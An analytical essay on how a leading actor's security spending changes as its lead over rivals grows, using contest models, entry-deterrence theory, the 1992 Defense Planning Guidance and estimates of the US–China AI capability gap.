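# How a leading actor's spending on security changes as its lead over rivals grows

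## The question and the terms it needs

Security spending is the part of its resources that an actor, in most of the literature a state, uses to reduce threats to itself. The United States did not disarm after 1991, even though the Soviet Union, its only equal, had collapsed and no other state came close. Because much security spending responds to rivals' strength, one might expect a state far ahead of its rivals to spend less, and the United States is the best-known case that does not fit. Gowa and Ramsay, in *Gulliver Untied* (2017), call its decision to keep up military spending "perhaps the most puzzling outcome of the Soviet collapse" and explain it as a way to discourage challengers.

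The American case raises the general question of how an actor's spending on security changes as its lead over its rivals grows. One can plot the answer as a curve, with the size of the lead on the horizontal axis and spending on the vertical axis. At least four shapes are plausible.

- The curve falls. Rivals who are far behind threaten less, so the leader needs less protection from them.
- It rises. The leader has more to lose and more money, and it may take on new interests abroad that need guarding.
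- It rises, then falls. An actor that has just edged ahead spends heavily to put its rivals off, and relaxes once nobody can realistically catch up.
- It falls only to a floor. Some threats, thieves and terrorists among them, do not shrink when the nearest great rival does. A leader may also fear that the gap would close if it stopped paying to keep it open.

These curves will be hard to distinguish using historical evidence alone. Very few states have ever led by a wide margin, and causation can also run from spending to the lead, since heavy spending on weapons widens a state's lead.

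AI developers and their governments now face the question too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, which nobody could clearly answer. Qian writes that American policy implies the answer "the larger, the better", and on that view no lead is ever large enough for the leader to relax.

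### Lead, spending and burden

Power commonly means either material resources or influence. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth separate the two in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, because a state with overwhelming resources still may not get the outcomes it prefers. Here, power means resources and the capabilities they pay for, because a state can spend only its resources. A power lead is the gap in power between the strongest actor and its nearest rival.

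That distance can be a difference, a ratio or a length of time, and these do not always change together. Suppose the leader has an economy of 100 and its rival one of 50. If both double, the lead measured as a difference also doubles, from 50 to 100, but the lead measured as a ratio stays at two to one.

Spending needs the same care. The security burden is security spending as a share of everything the actor has, for a state usually its gross domestic product (GDP). Spending S is then the burden b times the size of the economy Y:

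S = b × Y

Security spending and its burden, meaning the share of the economy it takes up, can move in opposite directions. If an economy grows from 100 to 200 while the burden drops from 5% to 3%, spending rises from 5 to 6. Rivals then face a bigger army even though taxpayers give up a smaller share of their income. For spending to fall after the economy has doubled, the burden would have to drop by more than half, to below 2.5%.

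Military spending can rise even as its share of GDP falls or stays the same. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), the standard source for these figures, American military spending rose 11% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, while its share of GDP fell from 3.4% to 3.1%. China's spending rose 62%, but its estimated share of GDP was 1.7% in both years because the economy kept pace.

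Over a longer period, the trend in American spending depends on the measure used. Ikenberry and colleagues put the American burden at nearly 10% of GDP on average between 1950 and 1970, when the Soviet Union was a rival, and at roughly 4% in 2009, when the United States had no equal. Judged by burden, the leader did relax, but the puzzle that Gowa and Ramsay describe concerns the level of spending. Both measures are useful, because rivals have to reckon with the absolute amount, while the burden is the better guide to what the leader's own people go without.

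### Racing, protective security and safety

A growing lead may affect three kinds of security spending differently. Racing spending increases or maintains an actor's capability relative to its rivals, through work such as weapons research for a state or training new models for an AI developer. Protective security keeps rivals from attacking, stealing or sabotaging what the actor already has. Safety investment lowers the chance that the actor's own technology causes a disaster. A leader might well spend less on racing because it is comfortably ahead, and more on protection because it now has more worth stealing. Total spending alone would not show either change.

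Military budgets do little to separate racing from protection. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* counts personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement, research and development, infrastructure, and military aid as military expenditure. These are types of cost, so a submarine counts as procurement whatever its purpose. In 2025 the United States put $9.9 billion into its nuclear-armed Columbia-class submarines and $13.9 billion into the conventionally armed Virginia class. SIPRI gives both as examples of spending meant to maintain American dominance in the Western Hemisphere and to deter China in the Indo-Pacific, and the cost of a submarine can't be divided between those two goals.

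Research and development is the spending category closest to pure racing. Ikenberry and colleagues think it may best reflect the long-term investment behind America's technical edge, and Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, put the American defence research budget alone at 80% of China's total defence spending. But research on missile defence is as much protection as racing.

SIPRI's total also leaves out civil defence, even though its purpose is protection, and counts military aid as the donor's spending. American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because the United States sharply reduced its financial military aid to other countries, so the drop is poor evidence of how safe the American government felt. SIPRI warns that military expenditure measures the resources put in and has no direct relation to the security that results.

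An AI developer can in principle record all three kinds of spending separately. Racing spending includes chips and electricity for training a stronger model. Protective security includes guards, background checks and hardened servers to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Protective security also includes measures against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Safety investment includes tests for dangerous behaviour and research into controlling a model. A few measures serve both security and safety, such as restricting who may use a powerful model, which makes theft and accidents less likely.

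A developer's largest sacrifice for safety may be time rather than money. If it holds back a finished model for two months of tests, it gives up two months of its lead. Amodei's remark concerns this kind of sacrifice, and he in effect treats the lead as the time a developer can spend on caution.

### How to measure a lead

For states, the most widely used measures are GDP and military spending. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States had about a fifth of world output and 43% of world military spending in 2009. The size of its economic lead over China depended heavily on the prices used. The American economy was a little over three times as large as China's at market exchange rates, but about 1.6 times as large after adjusting for what money buys in each country.

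Military spending has the same problem. SIPRI's latest figures put US spending at $954 billion in 2025, a third of the world total and 2.8 times China's estimated $336 billion. The ratio was 3.2 the year before. But SIPRI's estimate for China is around 1.4 times the official defence budget in most years, and using the official budget would put the American lead at about four to one. SIPRI also converts at market exchange rates, which it concedes do not always reflect differences in price levels. If soldiers and ships cost less in China, the real lead is smaller than 2.8 to one.

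A worse problem with measuring a lead by military spending is that spending is also what needs explaining. Under that measure, actors with larger leads spend more by definition. Output is a safer measure, though heavy military spending can affect it too.

In AI, analysts measure a lead in months or in points on an index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures cover models up to about the end of 2025.

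A gap measured in months is less precise than it sounds, because developers release models at intervals and a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier one of the leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the gap: counting from the leader's nearest lower-scoring model, counting from its nearest higher-scoring model, or fitting smooth lines through both sets of scores and comparing the lines. scaling01 prefers the fitted lines.

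Epoch's table shows why a lead is hard to measure in months. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.0 in late March, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in mid-April. The gap is four months if counted from Google's model and a little over three if counted from OpenAI's. Epoch's confidence interval for the Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which includes both American scores.

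A lead in points can't be reliably converted into a lead in months either. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It separately finds that open-weight models, those whose weights the developer publishes, have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. At the yearly rate, the frontier would take about seven months to rise 8 points, not four. Perhaps the frontier moved faster than its trend in that period, or the two averages treat the jumps between releases differently. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but this comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries.

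The choice of test matters even more. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article suggested that the Chinese lag might reach nine months, and cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for a slightly older pair of models. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which pushed the Chinese models down a little. But after a DeepSeek release in September, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had used a different test, LiveBench, and put the gap at only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on that test and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

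Rank is the least stable measure. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same Chinese series, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell only because American developers had released several better models.

A lag of six to nine months is a fair reading of the late-2026 figures, although the LiveBench results don't fit it. Months are probably the most useful unit for a question about spending, since a developer that waits gives up months. But leaders act on the lead they believe they have. Qian points out that many Americans still describe China as about to catch up, even though it has remained months behind on the indices. A government that believes this will budget accordingly.

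### Anarchy, realism and hegemony

Most theories of why states spend on security start from anarchy, meaning that no authority above the actors can protect them from one another. The word does not imply chaos. Two American AI companies are not in anarchy, because either can take the other to court, but an American developer and a Chinese one are much closer to it.

Realism is a family of theories that treat anarchy as the central fact of international politics. Realists argue that because nobody is bound to rescue a state in danger, each state must rely on its own strength and pay more attention to what others can do than to what they intend. They therefore usually predict balancing, in which weaker states build up their own forces or form alliances to offset the strongest one.

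Proponents of hegemonic stability theory, such as the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, argue that the international system is more stable when one dominant state makes and enforces the rules and pays more than its share for things that benefit everyone, such as a stable currency. On this view, part of the dominant state's military spending maintains that order, and that part would not fall merely because a rival had weakened.

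The two schools tend to use different terms for the leading state, "unipole" and "hegemon". A unipole is the single great power in a system where no other state comes close to it. The term refers only to resources, and Ikenberry and colleagues require a unipole to be in a class of its own in population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and the competence of its institutions. A hegemon is a leading state that also has a political relationship with others, because it sets and upholds rules for them. A state can have the means to do this without the will, as many historians think the United States did after the First World War. A unipole that kept to itself would have only its own territory and interests to defend, while a hegemon also has allies to defend, so its budget may depend more on how many it has promised to protect than on the size of its lead.

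## Why a larger lead can reduce spending

A leading actor may spend less as its lead grows because spending does little to change an outcome that is nearly settled. Economists model this as a contest in which each side spends resources it can't get back, win or lose, to raise its chance of winning a prize. The prize, worth V, might be control of a region or a weapon that only one side has. The contest success function converts the two amounts spent into each side's chance of winning. In the most popular version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance equals its share of total spending.

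### A contest between unequal sides

Suppose the leader's effort counts a times as much as the laggard's. If the leader spends x1 and the laggard x2, the leader wins with probability

a·x1 / (a·x1 + x2)

The lead, a, is the ratio of the leader's effectiveness per dollar to the laggard's. At a = 4, one dollar spent by the leader achieves as much as four spent by the laggard, perhaps because the leader has better engineers. This does not mean that the leader has four times the budget, and neither side has a budget limit in this model.

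Both sides choose at the same time, and each keeps spending until its last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. The last dollar adds V·a·x2/(a·x1 + x2)² for the leader and V·a·x1/(a·x1 + x2)² for the laggard. Both have to equal 1, which is possible only if x1 and x2 are the same. Writing x for that common amount and solving gives

x = aV/(1 + a)²

At this level neither side can gain by changing its own spending alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

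| Lead (a) | Spending by each side | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | 0.25V |
| 2 | 0.22V | 67% | 0.44V |
| 4 | 0.16V | 80% | 0.64V |
| 9 | 0.09V | 90% | 0.81V |

Suppose a has risen to 9 and each side still spends 0.25V. The leader already wins nine times in ten, so it has little left to gain, while the laggard's money is only a ninth as effective as the leader's. The last dollar each side spends now returns only 36 cents, so both have reason to spend less. The leader would cut its spending to about 0.14V even if the laggard changed nothing, and it cuts further, to 0.09V, because the laggard also cuts back. Economists call this loss of effort in unequal contests the discouragement effect.

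The leader's spending falls slowly as its lead grows. A leader that is twice as effective as its rival (a = 2) spends 11% less than it would at parity, and at a = 4 it spends 36% less. The laggard faces a stronger opponent even as the leader's budget shrinks, because the leader's effective effort, a·x1, rises from 0.25V at parity to 0.81V at a = 9.

The formula covers only spending on the race itself, not spending to prevent theft or accidents. It also assumes that each side chooses its spending without seeing the other's. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) shows that when early effort is visible, the first mover spends more to discourage those who come later, which gives a leader a reason to keep its budget high.

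### When the lead raises the stakes

A lead can also change what winning is worth. A state at the top may have more trade and territory that depend on staying there. Suppose effort now counts equally on both sides, but the prize is worth V1 to the leader and V2 to the laggard. The leader's last dollar adds V1·x2/(x1 + x2)² and the laggard's adds V2·x1/(x1 + x2)². Setting both equal to 1 shows that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes, and the leader spends

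x1 = V1²·V2/(V1 + V2)²

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, give a more general version of this result, which they credit to Malueg and Yates. The numbers below are for a laggard's stake fixed at 1.

| Leader's stake (V1) | Leader's spending | Leader's spending as a share of its stake | Laggard's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 |
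| 2 | 0.44 | 22% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 9% | 0.09 |

The leader's spending now rises with its lead, but at a slowing rate and never above V2. If the leader spent V2, the laggard would gain nothing from spending even its first dollar and would drop out, so the leader has no reason to spend more. The leader's spending still falls as a share of what it has at stake. The laggard's column is the same as in the first table, so we can't tell from the laggard's behaviour which kind of lead it faces.

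A real lead probably makes the leader's effort more effective and raises its stakes at the same time. If the leader's effort counts a times as much as its rival's, and the leader and rival value the prize at V1 and V2, the leader spends a·V1²·V2/(a·V1 + V2)², which is always less than V2/a. At a = 4 this limit is V2/4, which is what each side would spend if they were equally effective and both valued the prize at V2. So in this model, once the leader's effort counts four times as much, no increase in its own stakes can push its spending above the level at parity. At a = 2 the limit is V2/2, so higher stakes can push spending above that level. For example, a leader that values the prize four times as much as its rival spends 0.40·V2, compared with 0.25·V2 at parity.

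The second table also assumes that the laggard's stake stays constant. Suppose instead that it falls as the leader's stake rises, so that the two always add up to 2. The leader's spending then rises at first and later falls. It spends 0.25 when the stakes are equal, 0.28 when its stake is 1.5 and the laggard's is 0.5, and 0.16 when they are 1.8 and 0.2. As the leader's stake grows, total spending by the two sides rises if the laggard's stake is fixed but falls if the sum of the stakes is fixed.

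The discouragement effect therefore depends heavily on the model. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that it has no robust theoretical foundation, at least in single-round contests. They sort the common models into two classes: those in which inequality between the contestants can either raise or lower total effort, and those in which the answer depends crucially on how one defines inequality. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, is more favourable to the effect. He finds a form of collective discouragement across a large family of contests in which chance plays a part, provided that all contestants turn effort into results in the same way. Where they don't, his results need further conditions. A technological leader is likely to turn effort into results differently from its rivals, so Kirkegaard's main result gives only limited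 support for expecting a leader to spend less.

### Races with several stages

Weapons and AI models take many steps to build, and a side that is ahead after one step can still lose. Deng and colleagues trace the study of such contests to a 1987 article by Harris and Vickers. It distinguished a race, which the first side to complete a set number of steps wins, from a tug-of-war, which a side wins by building a large enough lead. The classic example of a race is the competition for a patent, because the firm that comes second gets nothing.

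The single-round formula is enough to solve a small patent race. Two equally able sides compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the first to win two rounds. If each has won one round, the next round decides the winner, and each side spends 0.25 on it. Each wins half the time, so the position is worth 0.5 minus the 0.25 spent, or 0.25, to each side.

When one side leads a winner-takes-all race by one round to nil, winning the next round gives it 1 and losing leaves it in a position worth 0.25, so the round is worth 0.75 to it. The laggard can only move from a position worth nothing to one worth 0.25. The leader spends 0.14 and the laggard 0.05, because the leader's next win would end the race, while the laggard's would only let it go on competing. But the leader spends less than the 0.16 it spent in the opening round, and much less than it would spend if the laggard drew level.

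This relaxation requires a lasting lead. In the tug-of-war that Deng and colleagues study, the leader's chance of winning the contest approaches certainty as its margin grows, and the laggard gives up even if many rounds remain. They attribute this to the long memory of such contests, in which an early win counts as much as a late one. They also examine a contest with a short memory, where a side must win a given number of rounds in a row and a single loss erases its lead.

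The shortest version of that contest, two wins in a row, makes a good comparison with the patent race.

| Position | First to two wins | First to two wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Opening round, each side | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Side with the lead | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Side behind | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| One win each | 0.25 each | cannot arise as a tie |

In the second column, a side doubles its spending when it takes the lead. A loss would give the rival the lead, so the leader has much to protect and the laggard has reason to keep trying. Deng and colleagues prove that when victory requires a long enough run of wins, the two sides together spend nearly the full value of the prize.

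They get the same result from a model in which outside shocks occasionally reopen the competition. Their examples include Nokia, which dominated mobile phones until the smartphone arrived, and Kodak, whose lead in film mattered much less once photography became digital. These examples illustrate the theorem but don't test it. But if technological change can cancel a lead, the lead's current size may be a poor guide to how much the leader can safely cut spending.

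### Races for military technology

A state that falls behind in weapons remains exposed, unlike a firm that loses a patent race, which can turn to another product. In *Military Technology Races* (*International Organization*, 1999), Koubi argues that a major innovation in weapons can dramatically change the international distribution of power, which is why superpowers often compete for technological superiority. Her example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable and left the United States dominant. The Soviet Union would then have had a reason to continue its own research even after losing the race.

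Under the formula for unequal stakes, that exposure could change which side spends more. Suppose being behind harms the laggard every year, so that catching up is worth 1 to it, while keeping its rival behind is worth only 0.5 to the leader. The laggard then spends 0.22 and the leader 0.11, whereas in the patent race the leader spent more. If being behind did less harm and catching up were worth only 0.25, the laggard would spend 0.06 and the leader would still spend 0.11.

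Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, had already found that the leader outspends the laggard, as in the patent race, and that both tend to spend more on weapons development when they are level. A leader therefore tends to spend less while it is clearly ahead than it would if its rival caught up. The leader may not outspend the laggard everywhere, though. Where being behind is dangerous, as it is between hostile nuclear powers, the laggard may have more at stake and so a stronger reason to spend.

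Imitation can lower or raise spending. If the laggard can copy a finished stage, the leader enjoys its advantage for a shorter time and has less reason to pay for it. The laggard can also wait and copy instead of inventing. Both effects reduce the value of winning, V, and spending in the basic contest falls in proportion to V. But copying also narrows the gap, which raises spending. If imitation cut the leader's advantage from a = 4 to a = 2, each side's spending would rise from 0.16V to 0.22V, and V would have to drop by 28% to cancel the increase. Theft of model weights could therefore raise or lower an AI developer's spending on the race.

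Predictions of this kind are hard to check against history. During the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Soviets kept their spending on military research secret, and governments did not always know who was ahead. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. A researcher testing a race model on that period has to decide whether to use the United States' actual position or the one many Americans believed it held, and the model may predict different spending for each. In the rivalry between India and Pakistan, India's economy is several times the size of Pakistan's, so a difference in spending may reflect what each country could afford more than its place in the race.

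### The paradox of power

The models so far leave out where the money comes from. The economist Jack Hirshleifer included this by modeling contenders who divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them. *The Paradox of Power* (1991) argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, even though one would expect the strong to grow stronger. They do so because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

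In a simple model, two states each divide their resources between production and fighting, then split their combined output in proportion to their fighting effort. In equilibrium, each side commits a quarter of their combined resources to fighting, provided the poorer side has that much. If both have 100, each commits 50. If the leader grows to 200 while its rival stays at 100, each commits 75. The share of its resources that the leader spends on fighting has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, while the rival's share has risen from 50% to 75%. They still split the output equally, although the leader started with twice as much. The poorer state fights so hard because it gives up little output of its own by doing so and can gain a lot of the leader's.

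In this example the leader's burden falls as its lead grows, but its spending rises by half. A falling burden is therefore weak evidence that a leading state feels safer. The American burden also fell while spending rose from 2016 to 2025, but a growing lead can't explain this, because China's military spending grew much faster in those years.

Hirshleifer limits the paradox to conflicts of moderate decisiveness, where a small advantage in fighting effort brings only a small advantage in the outcome. When decisiveness is high enough, the richer side gains relative to the poorer side. An early nuclear monopoly, or an AI system that gave its owner a decisive military advantage, would be closer to that case than a border dispute.

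Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in the laboratory. They compared play with the Nash equilibrium and with a cooperative outcome that would have given the group a larger total income, and the results overwhelmingly favoured Nash. This supports the paradox's assumption that each side looks after itself, but it isn't enough to establish the paradox.

### Evidence from games and experiments

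The discouragement effect is hard to test on states because no one can assign them rivals at random. Sports tournaments come closer to random assignment. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Darts suits this test because a player's score doesn't directly depend on what the opponent does, and the draw gives players stronger or weaker opponents partly by chance. Brox and Goller measured ability by a player's average over the previous two years and could compare how the same player performed against different opponents.

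As the theory predicts, underdogs scored about 0.75 points lower per three darts, where the average was 97.6, when the gap in ability widened by one standard deviation. Contrary to the theory, favourites scored about 0.25 points higher. Their improvement was larger in the first half of matches, disappeared in the second, and came mainly from the best players. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke under the pressure of a close match, or may fear the regret of losing to a much weaker opponent.

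The result is a reason not to assume that leaders relax, but it is a poor model of a defence budget. The contest formula applies to spending that has a cost. A government that cancels a weapon frees billions for other uses, whereas a darts player saves very little by concentrating less.

Laboratory contests do include that cost, since participants pay for their effort out of real or promised earnings. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, ran lottery contests, in which more effort buys a better chance of the prize. Their subjects invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal one, but as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal one. March and Sahm attribute this to aversion to disappointment. In an auction experiment by Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, which Brox and Goller describe, rules that favoured the weaker side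 encouraged it to compete, but the stronger side bid less aggressively. This also conflicts with the basic contest model, in which both sides try harder as the gap closes.

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) surveys laboratory experiments and reports that participants commonly spend significantly more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Most predictions about the direction of change hold up, including the discouragement effect. Together with the darts data, these experiments provide much stronger evidence that laggards reduce their effort than that leaders do. The model predicts that a leading state or company will spend less, but people in the leader's position often fail to make those savings.

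In Brox and Goller's data, favourites also scored lower when they could expect a stronger opponent in the next round, but underdogs did not. A standard explanation is that victory is worth less if a harder match follows. The effort of a leader with several rivals may therefore depend on what it expects to face after the current contest as well as on its current lead.

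## Why a leader may keep spending to discourage challengers

The contest models mostly describe two sides that are already competing. A leader without a serious rival can also try to stay so strong that nobody finds it worthwhile to become a rival. Economists call this entry deterrence. It could explain why a leader's spending stays high when no existing rival threatens it, roughly the position of the United States after 1991.

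### Gowa and Ramsay's argument

Other scholars had attributed the lack of balancing against the United States to its benevolence or to international institutions that limit how it uses its power. In *Gulliver Untied*, Gowa and Ramsay object that neither account explains why the United States kept up its military spending. If other states had no wish to challenge it, it could presumably have spent the money on something else.

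One explanation extends Kenneth Waltz's realist argument for balancing over time. It uses a simple model of the choice between "guns" (military power) and "butter" (everything else). A unipole that looks ahead may keep buying guns because a challenger might otherwise appear later. If potential challengers then decide not to compete, the unipole has pre-empted the balancing that Waltz expected.

Gowa and Ramsay claim only that the wish to deter a challenge can lead a unipole to keep spending. Whether the unipole does so depends on what a challenge would cost and what the challenger could win. Economists had already studied the same problem among firms.

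### How firms keep rivals out

Gowa and Ramsay cite a classic article by the economist Avinash Dixit, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), which was first a working paper and was published in a journal a year later. It considers an established firm and another firm thinking of entering its market. The established firm's earlier actions can change what the newcomer expects to happen after entry. Ellison teaches a three-stage version at MIT in *Strategic Investment*. The first firm invests, the second sees the investment and decides whether to pay the cost of entering, and if it enters, the two compete.

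The investment works by changing the first firm's later costs. University of Ferrara's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of slides on Dixit's model, gives each firm's total cost as

C = f + w·x + r·k

Here f is a fixed cost, w is the running cost per unit of output x, and r is the cost per unit of capacity k. Suppose w is 20 and r is 30. Another unit of output costs a firm 50 if it still has to build its factory, but only 20 if the factory is already built. If a newcomer drives the price down to 40, the firm with the factory keeps producing. The newcomer can foresee this and may conclude it would never earn back its fixed cost.

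The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms could also deter entry by holding idle capacity and threatening to use it. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Dixit showed that this result depended on a threat the firm would not carry out. Once a rival had entered, the firm would earn more by sharing the market than by flooding it, so a sensible rival would ignore the idle capacity.

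This objection matters for armies because most of an army is idle in peacetime. Idle forces deter a challenger only if it believes the leader would use them to resist. But idle capacity can still be useful in some models. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Deneckere and Faith (2000) assume that firms need time to build, and find that an established firm may hold idle capacity when entry is deterred. That assumption suits military competition fairly well, since warships take years to build.

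### What deterrence costs: an illustration

The following numbers are an illustration and come from none of these works. A leader already has military strength that cost it G. A challenger sees this and decides whether to pay a fixed cost F, for shipyards and a research base, to compete for a prize worth V. If it competes, it spends a further x. As in the basic contest, the leader's strength counts a times as much per dollar, so the challenger expects to gain

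V·x/(x + aG) − x − F

The challenger does best by spending x = √(VaG) − aG, which leaves it with (√V − √(aG))² − F. This falls to zero when the leader's strength reaches

G = (√V − √F)²/a

That amount is the deterrence floor, the least the leader must have spent to keep the challenger out. With V = 100, F = 16 and a = 1, the floor is 36. A challenger that competed anyway would spend 24 and win 40% of the time. Its expected winnings of 40 would just cover its spending of 24 and the fixed cost of 16.

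F is 16 throughout the table. The values in the last column hold if the challenger competes and both sides then spend as in the basic contest.

| Prize (V) | Leader's technical lead (a) | Deterrence floor (G) | Leader's gain from deterring | Leader's gain if the challenger competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 25 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 82 | 44 |
| 400 | 1 | 256 | 144 | 100 |
| 900 | 1 | 676 | 224 | 225 |

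A technical lead lowers the minimum a leader must spend to discourage challengers, and a more valuable prize raises it, so a leader whose position becomes both stronger and more valuable could end up spending more or less. The prize's value has a large effect. If a leader and its challenger are equally effective, a certain amount of spending protects a prize of 100. To protect a prize of 400 with the same spending, the leader would have to be about seven times as effective as the challenger.

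Deterrence stops being worthwhile when the prize is too large relative to the fixed cost. At V = 900, the leader does slightly better by spending 225 and letting the challenger compete than by spending 676 to keep it out. The fixed cost is essential because without it, as in the basic contest, a leader with no technical lead could keep the challenger out only by spending the full value of the prize.

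### The 1992 Defense Planning Guidance

American officials set out a very similar aim soon after the Soviet collapse. In *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment*, Vesser (1992) circulated inside the Pentagon a draft of the guidance on what the armed services should plan and budget for. Its first objective was to "prevent the reemergence of a new rival" on the scale of the Soviet Union. The United States would also keep the means to deter potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". This goes further than deterring an attack, since a state can aspire to a larger role without attacking anyone.

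Besides maintaining military strength, the plan's drafters wanted to persuade potential competitors that they didn't need a larger role to protect their legitimate interests. They also wanted to consider the advanced industrial nations' interests enough to keep those nations from challenging American leadership. In the illustration, such reassurance lowers what the challenger stands to gain. If competing were worth 64 to the challenger instead of 100, the floor would drop from 36 to 16.

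*Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) formally models a similar strategy. The first superpower to form a club of states can deter a second from forming its own by giving up some of its own gains to offer members a better deal. The strategy fails once small countries depend heavily enough on both superpowers.

A third part of the plan was reconstitution, the drafters' term for the ability to rebuild larger forces if a global threat appeared. It offers a cheaper kind of deterrence. Suppose the leader in the illustration has no forces ready but can arm as fast as any challenger. At a = 1, a challenger would gain 25 from the contest that follows, which covers its fixed cost of 16, so it competes. At a = 2, it would gain only 11, so it stays out even though the leader has spent nothing in advance. The argument for large standing forces is therefore strongest when the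 technical lead is small or the leader is slow to rearm.

Officials expected to have time to rearm. A March 1992 paper on the Guidance assumed seven to eight years' warning of a major threat, according to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of the declassified drafts with commentary.

Someone leaked the February draft to *The New York Times*, and the officials removed the phrase about a new rival after a public outcry. The change was mostly cosmetic. Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's head of policy, assured Defense Secretary Dick Cheney in May that the text "retains the substance you liked in the February 18th draft". Cheney published a version in January 1993 that kept the point about reconstitution.

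The drafts are good evidence that senior officials wanted to discourage challengers, but much weaker evidence that this aim determined the budget. According to the National Security Archive, Cheney and his advisers thought that spending at Cold War levels was no longer possible and were looking for cheaper ways to prevent future threats. Some officials may also have simply wanted to protect the budget. The source of an earlier leak complained that people in the military establishment were inventing alarming scenarios to prevent further cuts.

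### Deterring an attack and deterring competition

A state that only wants to avoid being attacked can usually spend less. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and then decide whether to attack. He finds conditions under which neither attacks. Each state then arms just enough to make an attack on it unprofitable and has no reason to buy more.

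In Powell's model, states choose their forces afresh each period, which Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, compares to deciding how many soldiers to employ each year. Fearon instead models weapons that accumulate. In the model's simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, so a higher m favors the defender. Two equal states build until neither could win by adding one more weapon while the other adds none. They stop at one weapon each if m is 3, at three if m is 1.5 and at 11 if m is 1.1. If m is 1, numbers alone decide the outcome and they never stop. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, similarly find that states need few arms to deter attack when defenders have a large advantage.

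At m = 3, a state is safe with just over a third of its rival's weapons. A leader with twice as many weapons as its nearest rival therefore has about six times what it needs to prevent a successful attack. If the rival disarms, the leader can safely disarm too. By this reasoning, the United States should have cut its forces deeply after 1991 if it was worried only about attack by another great power.

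The deterrence floor in the illustration depends on what a future challenger could gain and what competing would cost it, not on the rival's existing forces. The Soviet collapse need not have changed that gain or cost by much. This is the main reason Gowa and Ramsay's argument fits the American case better than Powell's does. It also makes their argument harder to disprove, since a leader can always point to a challenger that might appear.

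Fearon also examines unequal pairs of states, in which the leader does not always keep its arms to a minimum. A state that can build weapons faster tends to end up with more of them. When only one of the two wants to conquer the other, its target arms more on average, because the would-be conqueror has no use for an army it can't expect to gain from.

### Visible and lasting forces

Spending can discourage only those who know about it. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, writes that deterrence requires the adversary to perceive both the capability and the will to carry out a threat. A secret weapons programme may help a leader win a later contest, but it won't discourage rivals from entering that contest. If a leader sets its budget to deter challengers, one would expect much of the money to go to visible assets, such as aircraft carriers and overseas bases. The February 1992 draft planned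 for 12 carrier groups, although other missions could also justify them.

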